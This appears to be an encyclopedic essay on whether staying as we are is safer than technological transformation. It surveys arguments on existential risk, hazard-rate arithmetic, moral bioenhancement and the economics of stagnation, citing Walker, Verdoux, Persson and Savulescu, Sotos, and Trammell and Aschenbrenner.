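# Is staying as we are safer than technological transformation? Human violence, competition and the risk of stagnation

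## The question and three meanings of "staying as we are"

Philosophers, economists and critics of technology disagree about whether humanity is safer staying as it is or changing itself and its world through technology. The question belongs to the study of existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of the human species or to its whole future. The usual examples are genetic engineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, but the wish to slow development for safety's sake is older than these. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) traces it back at least to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report of the Club of Rome. More recently, the Australian Treasury (2026) published a lecture on extinction risk in May that includes a section on how such risk relates to economic growth.

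Many people see keeping humanity as it is as the safe default. Humans have survived so far, and a redesigned species or a new kind of machine might go wrong irreversibly. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel complains that "simply making sure that humanity remains human" is the most ignored of the handful of obvious goals for the long-term future. He thinks the average person would care about it.

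The reply is that no option is safe. According to First Things' *Saving Humanity One Chip at a Time* (2009), the philosopher Mark Walker thinks transhumanism is civilisation's best chance of survival. Transhumanism is the thesis that people can and should use technology to improve human biology, including intelligence, mood, lifespan and virtue. A writer in The New Atlantis summed up Walker's case as a choice of the best among bad options, which is fair, since Walker admits that transhumanism is risky. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar point about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He writes that the choice is "between different risky trajectories", and that the path without superintelligence has hazards of its own.

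### Three options under one name

Part of this disagreement comes from the phrase "the status quo", which covers at least three different options.

One meaning is *unchanged humanity*, which is leaving human biology and psychology as they are, whatever happens to other technology. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama holds a position of this kind. *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (Verdoux, 2009) explains that Fukuyama thinks equal rights rest on an essence that all humans share, so altering that essence would remove a support for liberal politics. He objects to engineering people but would let the engineering of the world continue. Walker calls this policy "steady-as-she-goes".

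Another meaning is *halted technology*, in which technological development stops at about its present level, for a time or for good. Few people propose stopping everything. The more common proposal is relinquishment, a deliberate and lasting renunciation of one dangerous field. The computer scientist Bill Joy proposed moratoria on nanotechnology in 2000, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have more recently called for a global ban on advanced AI. Walker, whom Verdoux quotes, points out that complete immunity from the dangers of genetic engineering would also require destroying tools and knowledge that already exist. Anarcho-primitivists want to return to the life of hunter-gatherers, so their position is not really a form of staying as we are.

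The last meaning is *business as usual*, in which technology advances with no deliberate halt and no deliberate change to human nature. This is what happens in practice if nobody decides anything. It resembles Fukuyama's position, but his requires a rule against altering people and someone to enforce it, which may be hard. Verdoux doubts that anyone could enforce such a rule and expects a ban to drive the experiments underground.

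An argument against one of these options may not apply to the others. For example, the claim that people are too quarrelsome to live safely with home-made pathogens counts against leaving humanity unchanged while biotechnology keeps advancing. Someone with Joy's views could accept that claim, because halting technology would keep the pathogens out of reach if the halt worked and came early enough.

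One objection to halting comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues in *Securing posterity* (Works in Progress, 2020) that a world that stopped growing would stay at its present high level of risk until a nuclear war or an environmental disaster destroyed it. Fukuyama can accept this argument, since a society can keep developing vaccines and cleaner power stations without editing anyone's genome.

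Walker's case against business as usual, as The New Atlantis describes it, starts from the claim that more and more people are becoming capable of greater and greater harm, particularly through biotechnology. This is a reason to act, but it could justify several responses. Supporters of relinquishment want to remove the tools, while Walker wants to improve the people who hold them. A third response, stricter control of laboratories, would leave the people and most of the technology alone.

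### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom coined the term "existential risk", and the original 2002 definition covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A humanity that survived for a million years but could never develop any further would have lost most of its potential, so on this definition permanent stagnation can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies of it. Some readers object to using one name for extinction and permanent stagnation, as the essay *Existential risk is badly named* does. Keeping them apart is also practical, because if a permanent halt is a catastrophe by definition, halting loses the comparison before we consider any evidence about wars or weapons. It is clearer to ask first which option makes extinction or irrecoverable collapse less likely, and then how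 bad it would be to stand still.

Ordinary violence is also distinct from a threat to humanity's survival. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people but did not bring the species close to extinction. According to Bostrom, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from rare natural events such as the impact of a very large asteroid or comet. People had already been killing each other for many thousands of years. A high rate of killing therefore doesn't threaten humanity's survival unless someone has a means of destruction that can reach nearly everyone, or a conflict sets off something that nobody can stop. Humanity's survival could also be threatened without violence, since an accident in a peaceful laboratory could in principle end the species. The historical record of violence is therefore relevant to the question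 only when combined with a claim about what violent people would do with much stronger weapons.

Bostrom observes that 170,000 people die every day and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The comparison fits each person now alive, but not the species, which can outlast all of its present members as it always has. Bostrom says the paper takes a "person-affecting" stance, which counts the interests of existing people, and leaves the interests of possible future generations for other work. Anyone who applies the comparison to humanity as a whole has to show separately that humanity has a fatal condition.

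### How risk adds up over time

To say what a fatal condition would be for a species, it helps to have some notation. The *hazard rate* is the probability per unit of time, usually per year, that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. *Cumulative risk* is the hazard rate added up over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate at time *t* as δ(t) and the probability of surviving until then as

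S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds),

or, counting in whole years,

S = exp(−sum of the yearly hazards).

The exponential appears because surviving a century means surviving every year of it. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving one year is 0.999, and the chance of surviving a hundred is 0.999 to the power of 100. When the yearly hazards are small, the exponential of minus their sum gives almost exactly the same number.

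If the hazard is a constant 0.1% a year, the hazards over a century sum to 0.1, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, and the risk of catastrophe is about 9.5%. Over a thousand years they sum to 1, so the chance of survival is e^(−1), or about 37%, and the risk is about 63%. The 0.1% rate is only an illustration, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The table gives results for some other constant rates.

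| Hazard rate per year | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years | Risk over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 63% | 99.995% | practically 100% |

The top row is an upper limit for natural catastrophes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take it from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who estimated it in 2019 from the record of large natural disasters and the typical survival of other mammal species. Catastrophes that people might cause have no comparable record, so estimates of their risk rest only on expert judgement. Verdoux cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of a 30% chance of extinction within 500 years and the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% chance this century. If the annual risk is constant, these come to about 0.07% and 0.7% a year, a tenfold difference.

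Any constant hazard above zero eventually makes catastrophe certain. Humanity can survive forever only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite. If the rate starts at 0.1% a year and drops by 1% of its value each year, the hazards sum to 0.1 over all future years. The total risk is then 9.5%, the same as for one century at a constant 0.1% a year. The *time of perils* hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. Works in Progress credits the phrase to Carl Sagan.

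Any constant annual risk above zero makes extinction certain eventually, but the size of the risk determines how long that is likely to take. At 0.1% a year the average wait is a thousand years, and at 1 in 870,000 it is 870,000 years. Only the first would worry a government. The size of the present risk therefore matters as much as whether it is above zero, and so does uncertainty about it. If the true rate is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, the average is still 0.1%, but the risk over a thousand years is about 43%, compared with 63% if the rate is known to be 0.1%.

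### State risk and transition risk

*State risk* lasts as long as a society stays in a given condition, such as holding nuclear arsenals. *Transition risk* comes from the step to a new technology and ends once society has taken that step. Bostrom, who seems to have introduced the distinction in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls transition risk *step risk*.

State risk accumulates over time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid: if nobody can deflect it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could arrive. Each year in a risky state adds to the total risk, which is a reason to leave that state early. Step risk, the risk of a transition, does not generally depend on how long the transition takes, so there is no general presumption in favor of hurrying or delaying it. Delay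 helps if people use the time to make the transition safer.

A transition with a probability *p* of catastrophe multiplies the chance of survival by (1 − p) once. A transition risk of 10% reduces that chance about as much as 105 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what comes afterwards. If the new technology leaves the yearly hazard at 0.1%, humanity has taken the 10% risk and gained no safety.

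The same difference separates two common analogies for dangerous technology. In Russian roulette, the player can put down the gun and walk away unharmed, so all of the risk lies in playing. Bostrom's heart patient faces a small risk each day without surgery, and that risk accumulates. Comparing the development of a technology to Russian roulette therefore assumes that staying as we are is safe. In the revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point to a growing literature in economic theory that makes the same assumption, treating stagnation as perfectly safe, with a hazard rate of zero. This assumption is wrong if any existing technology carries a lasting existential risk, though how far the rate is from zero remains an open question.

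A technology can bring both transition risk, while people are learning to build it, and state risk, for as long as they keep it. Nuclear arsenals, for example, remained dangerous after the first bomb worked. EA Forum notes that natural risks tend to be state risks and man-made ones transition risks. It infers that most existential risk comes from moving to new states, since man-made risks are much the larger share. That inference is shaky because man-made risks can also be state risks.

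### Four views

Walker and Verdoux argue that leaving human nature unchanged is too dangerous, because people will soon be able to destroy civilisation. They consider altering people less risky.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that halting technology is dangerous because it would keep the hazard rate fixed above zero, when further growth might lower it.

Fukuyama and Hoel, and Yudkowsky and Soares in the case of AI, consider transformation the greater danger because it could destroy humanity or what is worth protecting in it.

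Others hold that institutions can make people safe without changing them, through laws, treaties and states strong enough to keep the worst technologies from being built or used.

A person can hold more than one of these at once. Bostrom now warns against treating life without superintelligence as a safe baseline. According to *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, he has also argued for states with global reach and greater powers of surveillance, so that they can prevent the invention of a technology that would devastate civilisation.

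## The view that unchanged human nature is too dangerous to keep

Mark Walker wrote the 2009 essay "Ship of Fools" to answer critics who call transhumanism a needless gamble. In a passage that First Things reprinted, he grants that creating posthumans, successors so altered that they would form a new genus, "may be a very dangerous social experiment". But he thinks not trying is more dangerous, because technological advance makes it highly probable that a future with only humans will end in extinction.

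His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Genetic engineering has a dual use, since the knowledge that helps to cure diseases also helps to make them. As the tools spread, the power to end civilisation passes from a few governments to many individuals.
2. Relinquishment would fail, because the knowledge and equipment are already widespread and no country would disarm without assurances about the rest.
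3. A ban on altering humans would leave the dangerous tools in use for everything else.
4. Posthumans would add little to the danger, since humans will soon be able to destroy civilisation anyway, and wiser and kinder beings might reduce it.
5. Creating posthumans is therefore the least dangerous course.

Fukuyama would forbid only the engineering of people, and Walker objects that this policy offers no answer to the dual-use problem. The objection is fair, because a rule against editing embryos would not stop someone from making a virus.

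The fourth step is weaker. The New Atlantis quotes Walker's reason for it, that "posthumans probably won't have much more capacity for evil than we have". But the danger depends on how likely the worst act is as well as how bad it would be. Even if ending civilisation is the worst thing either a human or a posthuman could do, the danger would grow if posthumans found it ten times easier. The New Atlantis also questions whether humans are near the limit of their capacity for evil, since neuroscience may open new ways to hurt and degrade people.

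The New Atlantis remarks that, at one level, the argument might look like a tautology: if the project produces more virtuous beings, they will behave more virtuously. Walker can answer that he is only comparing bets, and that a bet may be worth taking without a guarantee. But then he needs to estimate the chance that the project works. If that chance is one in twenty, most of the expected benefit disappears while the danger of the experiment remains. We might also fail to recognise success. The New Atlantis compares us to a cat that cannot see why its owner is doing it a favour by feeding it less.

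A reader commenting under that reply raises what may be the more damaging objection, that Walker never explains how posthumans would stop a malicious biohacker. Creating wise posthumans would not make existing humans less dangerous. Walker's answer seems to be that posthumans would lead, since he calls "the brightest and most virtuous" the best candidates to guide civilisation through the danger. As the commenter notes, though, the wisest and best people don't run the world now, and it is unclear why wise and virtuous posthumans would.

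### Verdoux's pessimistic version

In 2009, many transhumanists believed that technology had always improved human life and would continue to do so. Verdoux rejects that belief but still reaches Walker's conclusion, calling the position "rational capitulationism".

Part of the case against progress concerns future risks. Bostrom listed 23 categories of existential risk in 2002, compared with one or two before 1945, and Verdoux infers a 12- to 23-fold increase within a century. If the most dangerous technologies are developing exponentially, the risks may be growing exponentially too, up to a point that Verdoux calls an "existential risk singularity". The count is poor evidence of growing risk, because four of the 23 categories are just labelled "something unforeseen" and, as Verdoux concedes, a longer list does not have to mean a higher probability. In *Rational Capitulationism*, a short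 restatement published under the name Torres (2009), Verdoux also concedes that defensive technology may grow just as fast.

Verdoux's historical argument is better. People who believe in progress tend to count the problems technology has solved and forget how many it created. Suppose engineers one day build microscopic police robots to protect the world from "grey goo", runaway machines that copy themselves by consuming living things. Historians might record a triumph, but the robots would only restore the safety humanity has today, when grey goo doesn't exist. Verdoux also cites evidence from the anthropologist Mark Cohen that human health declined after the invention of farming and, for most people, did not recover until the twentieth century.

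Verdoux argues that transhumanism would increase the chance of self-annihilation, but that every proposed alternative would increase it more. Moratoria would drive research into the hands of amateurs working in secret. A return to hunting and gathering could not feed anything like the present population, and the transition itself would be a catastrophe. Verdoux therefore considers transhumanism the least unsafe option, with the added hope that cognitively enhanced people would understand the dangers better.

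An argument by elimination needs a complete list of options, and this one leaves out the licensing of laboratories, the screening of DNA orders and most of what governments do about dangerous materials. The second premise also needs more support than Verdoux gives it, because a ban that some people evade is not necessarily worse than deliberately developing the same technology. Torres calls the endorsement of transhumanism tentative, which seems about right given the strength of the argument.

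### Persson and Savulescu's case for moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu start from the same fear, but they want to improve the people who already exist. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they expect that "perhaps millions" of people will acquire the power to destroy life on Earth this century. They conclude that it is urgent to find biological means of moral enhancement, alongside education.

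Persson and Savulescu's first premise is that harming is easier than benefiting. Most drivers could kill several people any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save that many. Persson and Savulescu explain this by comparing a life to a house of cards. A life depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them is enough to end it, while sustaining it requires all or most of them. The most extreme harm, which they call Ultimate Harm, is an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. Nobody can do equal good, because no rescue guarantees that life will continue forever.

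The bioethicist John Harris finds this premise "totally implausible". His *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) contrasts Persson and Savulescu's example, the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, with Jasper Schuringa, who overpowered a bomber on an airliner carrying 290 people, and with the vaccination campaign that eradicated smallpox. Persson and Savulescu answer that Schuringa could save those lives only because someone else had threatened them, which rarely happens. They add that the smallpox campaign took ten years and had to reach every country, while a coordinated release of the virus in major airports would spread it much faster.

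For existential risk, Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument, because defences must stop every attack. But their example of the driver shows that people very rarely do the harm they could do. They note that pilots, doctors and chefs have power over hundreds of lives, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing it. We can therefore infer from the ease of harming people how many could cause a disaster, but very little about how many would.

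Persson and Savulescu's other premise, as Sotala (2012) summarises their book *Unfit for the Future* in *Book review*, is that human morality evolved to support cooperation in small groups. People willingly make sacrifices for those they know, but dealing with nuclear weapons and climate change requires sacrifices for strangers. Powell and Buchanan reply that people extend their concern to outsiders when their surroundings don't signal a threat, so social reform may work better than changing people's biology. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) accept that this partly explains racism and sexism, but say it does not explain why people care more about family than strangers, more about identifiable victims than statistical ones, and more about the near future than the distant one.

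These biases may well explain why voters neglect climate change, but not why someone would release a plague, because feeling little for statistical lives doesn't make a person want to end them. Persson and Savulescu are describing two problems, widespread indifference and malice in a few people, and a treatment for one might do little about the other.

### The arithmetic of many capable people

The argument about the malicious few has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that *N* people are each able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that one of them does not is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself *N* times. So

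yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

When *Np* is small, this is almost exactly *Np*. With *p* at one in a million, 10,000 capable people give a yearly risk of about 1%. A million capable people give about 63%. (The figure isn't 100%, because in some years more than one person would act and in others nobody would.)

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses this model to estimate how long a technical civilisation can expect to last. In the model, the median survival time is about 0.7/(Np) years, or 70 years with 10,000 such people and a little over eight months with a million.

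Sotos puts *N*, the number of people who could end civilisation, at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how far biotechnology might raise it, Sotos searched the medical database PubMed for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found about 1.5 million author names, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. Both figures describe a pool from which *N* could grow if the work became easier, rather than *N* itself. Making a new pathogen is much easier than making one that kills nearly everybody, and Sotos notes that far fewer people actually engineer organisms.

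The table gives the yearly risk for several values of *N* and *p*.

| Capable people (N) | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 30,000 | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 180,000 | 16% | 1.8% | 0.018% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |

Nobody has measured *p*, and plausible guesses range across the whole table. In the model, every attempt also succeeds and each person decides independently. For these reasons, it can't establish that the danger is high. But it does show that a level of human wickedness that is harmless when two people have the means could be fatal when a million do, even if human nature stays the same. That is the best reason to take Walker, Persson and Savulescu seriously, and it doesn't depend on people being especially violent.

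### How far moral enhancement would have to reach

Moral enhancement is meant to lower *p*. In the worst case above, there are a million capable people and *p* is one in a million. Suppose a treatment removed all risk from anyone who took it. If 90% of them took it, 100,000 would remain untreated, and the yearly risk would still be 9.5%. Treating 99% would lower the yearly risk to 1%. Treating 99.9% would lower it to 0.1%, which still means a 63% risk over a thousand years.

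Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the untreated are no more dangerous than the rest. Suppose instead that ten of the million each have a one-in-ten chance of acting in a given year and that everybody else is harmless. The average *p* is still one in a million, but the yearly risk is about 65%, and treating all of the harmless people would not reduce it. Sotos makes the same point with the extreme case of one person whose *p* is 1 because they learn the techniques in order to end civilisation.

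Persson and Savulescu saw this problem in 2008. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, the paper Harris was replying to, they wrote that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, because those who most need it are least likely to want it. Gibson (2020) says in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* that they have since moved away from compulsion, and proposes a voluntary programme that would work like vaccination. Studies of workplace rudeness suggest that bad behaviour spreads from person to person, so if enough people took the treatment, bad behaviour would become rarer even among those who refused. This might shrink the violent movements that recruit and encourage killers. It would do less to stop lone attackers, and Gibson accepts that police and counterterrorism would still have to deal with them.

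Another option is to treat only the most dangerous people. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, published in 2024, points out that the benefits could be most dramatic in psychopaths, given the harm they do. To reduce existential risk this way, someone would first have to identify the few people who would misuse a pathogen. A government that could do so reliably could also keep them out of laboratories.

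Accidents also limit what moral enhancement could achieve. Harris borrows from Martin Rees the worry that a global village will have its global village idiots, and kind people can still make careless mistakes. In the model, *p* includes folly and ineptitude as well as hatred. If half of a one-in-a-million *p* came from error, eliminating malice would cut the yearly risk posed by a million people from 63% to 39%. Persson and Savulescu agree that moral enhancement is not enough, and claim only that it is necessary. Walker's proposal is broader, since he traces fears about the misuse of technology to "stupidity or viciousness" and wants to reduce both.

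### When enhancement makes things worse

Making people cleverer could also raise *N*. In their 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so give malicious people better weapons. The Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes their fear that we may soon reach a state where "a single satanic character could eradicate all life on Earth". They concluded that cognitive enhancement would carry an unacceptable risk unless it was accompanied by a moral enhancement that reached everyone. Verdoux fears the same weapons but recommends cognitive enhancement as part of the remedy.

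The order matters because if enhancement raised the number of capable people from 10,000 to 100,000, *p* would have to fall to a tenth of its former value just to keep the risk the same. Sotos describes a future in which hospitals employ a million people to write genetic programs for individual patients and package them in viruses. Holding the risk of catastrophe to 1% over ten years would require each employee's *p* to be below one in a billion per year. Re-engineering human biology on a large scale would probably need a comparable workforce.

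Intelligence does not guarantee good conduct either. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that the most intelligent people may become malevolent or ill, and may excel in one field while failing completely in morality. It adds that expert software could raise *N* by making biotechnology easier to use, without altering anyone's brain.

Harris thinks that delay is the greater danger. Cognitive enhancement might bring faster vaccines, better forecasts of asteroid strikes and fewer mistakes by tired doctors, so he thinks people would die every day that the world waited for moral enhancement. He reads Persson and Savulescu as asking for such a wait, which is understandable given the wording of their 2008 paper. They deny it, saying that faster science is worse only "in one respect" and that they need science to discover moral enhancement in the first place. Gordon and Ragonese,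 in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that putting moral enhancement first would also threaten its own development. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) doubts that anyone can separate the two aims cleanly, since thinking well already requires certain moral goods.

Whether cleverer people would be safer depends largely on whether attack or defence gains more from faster science. In Sotos's model, a working defence lowers *N* because it removes an attacker's ability to end civilisation. But a defence works only if someone detects the attack, identifies the agent, and develops, manufactures and distributes a remedy before the disease takes hold. Harris hopes that enhanced scientists would produce a vaccine in time, but that covers only some of these steps.

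### Freedom and reasoning

Harris's deeper objection comes from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that someone who cannot do wrong deserves no credit for doing right, and he would not want to give up freedom even for survival. Gibson reports that the philosopher Vojin Rakić goes further, calling compulsory moral enhancement itself a form of Ultimate Harm because it would destroy something essential to being human.

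Persson and Savulescu reply with a dilemma. If freedom is compatible with our choices having causes, then a treatment that causes better choices doesn't remove it. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines our choices, then no treatment can be fully effective, and some freedom survives. Either way, they say, enhanced people would act for reasons, as the most virtuous people do now. This is a good answer about the nature of free will, but it doesn't settle whether a state may alter people's characters against their will. It also has a drawback, because if our choices aren't fully determined, a treated person might still release the virus. The objection concerns whether moral enhancement would be worth any loss of freedom, and someone who shares Harris's values could still accept that it would reduce the risk.

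Harris thinks that reasoning and education are the only proven forms of moral enhancement. Racism rests partly on false beliefs, which evidence can correct, and he credits education, law and public disapproval with reducing it dramatically over the past century. He also fears that a drug would be too blunt, because a person who felt no strong aversion to anyone would feel none towards a torturer, and such feelings may be part of morality. Persson and Savulescu answer that people often know what is right but fail to do it, as Harris acknowledges. They suspect that much anti-racism is a façade, and point to the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s.

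Both sides argue mainly about ordinary people. The case for education is strong there, because education has a track record and biomedical enhancement has almost none. Neither side shows that its method would reach the one person in a million on whom the risk calculation depends.

### The evidence that any treatment works

Persson and Savulescu think that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis. They cite similarities between identical twins and research suggesting that women are on average more empathetic than men, and infer that biomedical methods might make men more moral by making them more like women in this respect. But a trait can have a biological basis without anyone knowing how to improve it. Their example of a treatment that already works is hormonal castration, which reduces the risk that paedophiles will offend. It works by suppressing sexual desire altogether,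 which they describe as a drawback.

The drug research falls far short of supporting the argument. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* criticises supporters for extrapolating from a small number of studies of substances such as oxytocin, propranolol and serotonin. A later trial, *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* (2024), gave 180 adults oxytocin, vasopressin or a placebo as a nasal spray. Oxytocin increased the guilt and shame that people reported when they considered situations involving intentional harm, and made them less willing to endorse harming some people for a greater good. The trial measured feelings and judgements about imagined cases, so it doesn't show that anyone went on to behave better. The change in judgement may not even be an improvement, since a utilitarian would say that it is sometimes right to harm one person to save five.

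Reviews of the field have mostly covered ethical arguments. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* collected reasons for and against in 2014, including criticism that Walker's Genetic Virtue Project apparently puts society's interests ahead of those of the person it would alter. In January 2025 a group that includes Savulescu published *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, a plan to review the ethical arguments about using psychedelic drugs for moral enhancement. Neither paper was designed to test whether a treatment improves conduct. In the argument about herd immunity, Gibson assumes that an effective treatment has already been developed.

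Even a proven treatment would need people to run the programme. The 2014 post *moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed*, on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, which Savulescu directed, argues that if people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu say, their deficiencies will affect the policies they design. Flawed people have still built courts and schools that made others behave better, so improvement is possible. But the problem is more serious for a compulsory programme that has to reach everyone, including those in charge of it.

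Persson and Savulescu admit that effective techniques for moral enhancement are "not imminent" and will take "quite possibly too much time". If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1%, the chance of one during a thirty-year wait is 26%. At a yearly risk of 63%, catastrophe is almost certain during the wait, and at 0.001%, there is little need for the treatment. Moral enhancement would therefore be most useful against a danger that is serious but slow. Until it exists, any protection has to work with people as they are.

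## The view that halting technology is dangerous

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner think it is too late to make ourselves safe by halting technology, rather than by changing people so that they can be trusted with the most dangerous tools. Nuclear weapons already exist, and so does much of the knowledge needed to engineer a pathogen. A society that halted technology today would keep these dangers for as long as it lasted, and would give up the chance to invent technology that could end them.

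Aschenbrenner argues in *The Risks of Stagnation* (2020) that "it is stagnation that is risky" and that growth leads to safety. Growth may raise the danger at first, but it also makes people richer. Richer people value staying alive more, so their society moves resources into safety, and faster growth makes this happen sooner. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) reprints the main passage.

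The philosopher William MacAskill reached a similar view in the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, which has a chapter on stagnation. MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without ropes. A climber who stays still will tire and eventually fall, so it is better to keep climbing to the top. The comparison assumes that continued progress can bring humanity to a point of safety, and much of the dispute is about whether it can.

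### Why a permanent halt ends in catastrophe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model with no people or policy, in which the level of technology, *A*, rises over time without limit. Technology here includes both dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as detecting new diseases, making vaccines and running quarantines. The hazard rate, δ(*A*), depends only on the level of technology and is above zero at every level.

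Over all future time, cumulative risk is

X = ∫₀^∞ δ(Aₜ) dt,

and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X).

The useful step is to add up the same risk by technology level instead of by year. Write Ȧ for the speed at which technology advances. Crossing a small step dA takes dA/Ȧ years, so

X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA,

where the integral now runs over every technology level from today's upwards. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time that society spends there. Suppose that one stage of development carries a hazard of 0.2% a year. Crossing it in 50 years adds 0.10 to cumulative risk, and crossing it in 25 years adds 0.05. The danger in any given year is the same, but there are fewer such years.

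A permanent halt is the extreme case. Society stays at one level of technology forever, so X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

If humanity's cumulative risk over all future time was going to be finite, faster progress makes it smaller and improves the chance of survival. If it was going to be infinite, humanity was never going to survive indefinitely. A temporary burst of speed doesn't change that, but a permanent acceleration may make the cumulative risk finite. Faster progress doesn't make indefinite survival less likely in either case, though it can look reckless at the time because reaching a more dangerous level of technology sooner raises the hazard rate for a while. In slides presented in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether risky growth is an "illusion" of this kind.

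By contrast, a boom followed by a bust raises total risk if the higher level of technology is more dangerous. If technology jumps ahead for a decade and then drops back to its old path, society spends that decade at the higher level without saving time elsewhere.

The model also implies, oddly, that going back to a safer time could be dangerous. If a disaster returned the world to its condition in 1924, the hazard rate would probably be lower than today's at first. But unless the survivors stayed at that level, they would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that enough replays of the past century would end in catastrophe.

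The argument so far gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. If every new level of technology is more dangerous than the last, X is infinite with or without a halt. The case for growth in this first model is therefore a kind of bet. Growth can save us only if more advanced technology turns out to be safe, so we may as well act as if it will. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this would mean accelerating on "blind hope".

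### Safety as a luxury

To supply the missing reason, their second model adds a planner who decides how much of the world's potential consumption to give up for safety. Potential consumption equals the technology level *A*, and people consume a fraction *x* of it, so consumption is C = A·x. An *x* of 1 means no precautions, and a lower *x* could mean spending money on detecting pandemics or banning a profitable but risky production method.

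The hazard rate is

hazard = d·A^α·x^β,

where *d* is a constant that sets the overall scale. The exponent α measures how fast danger grows with technology if precautions stay the same, and it is above zero, which concedes to the pessimists that progress is dangerous when nothing else changes. The exponent β measures how strongly precautions reduce the danger. The model requires β to be greater than α, and also greater than 1.

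A society can always use new technology to become safer without becoming poorer, as long as β is greater than α. Suppose α = 1, β = 2 and technology doubles. With no precautions, the hazard doubles too. But if people keep consuming what they did before and spend all the new capacity on safety, *x* falls to a half, and the hazard is 2 × (½)² = half of what it was. If β is not greater than α, the only way to hold the danger down for good is to let consumption fall towards zero, which the economists count as another way of destroying civilisation.

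Whether the planner spends on safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number, γ. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ), where C is current consumption. If γ is 1, a person who is twice as rich gets half as much from an extra dollar, and if γ is higher, less than half.

Now compare the two sides of the planner's decision. Raising consumption by 1% is worth 1% of C × C^(−γ), which is C^(1−γ). The same 1% rise in *x* increases the hazard by about β%, and the loss from that is β × hazard × *v*, where *v* is the value of civilisation's whole future to the planner. At the best level of precaution the two are equal, so

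hazard = C^(1−γ) / (β·v).

If γ is greater than 1, the numerator in this equation shrinks as people get richer, while *v* rises only to a ceiling. If technology also grows at a steady percentage rate, the hazard eventually falls by a steady percentage each year. Its sum over all future years is then finite, so humanity has some chance of surviving for good.

If γ is 1, the numerator stays constant and *v* grows linearly, so the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t. Catastrophe still happens eventually, because the sum of 1/t grows without limit. If γ is below 1, the numerator and *v* end up growing at the same rate, and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. Survival is therefore possible on the planner's path only when γ is greater than 1.

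Early on, the equation doesn't apply, because giving up any consumption isn't worthwhile. People are poor, so an extra dollar matters a lot to them, and the future they would protect is worth less. The planner leaves *x* at 1, and the hazard grows with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, precautions become worthwhile and the hazard starts to fall. This rise and fall is called the *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after a pattern some economists have found in pollution, which tends to increase while a country industrialises and decrease once its people are rich enough to care about it.

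Growth can bring this about even if the planner isn't especially concerned about posterity. In the model's main example, the planner discounts future welfare at 2% a year, so a benefit a century away counts for about an eighth as much as the same benefit now.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) *(The Returns to Science)* points to work by the economist Charles Jones showing that health has taken a much larger share of spending over time, and to the sharp rise in research on alternative energy.

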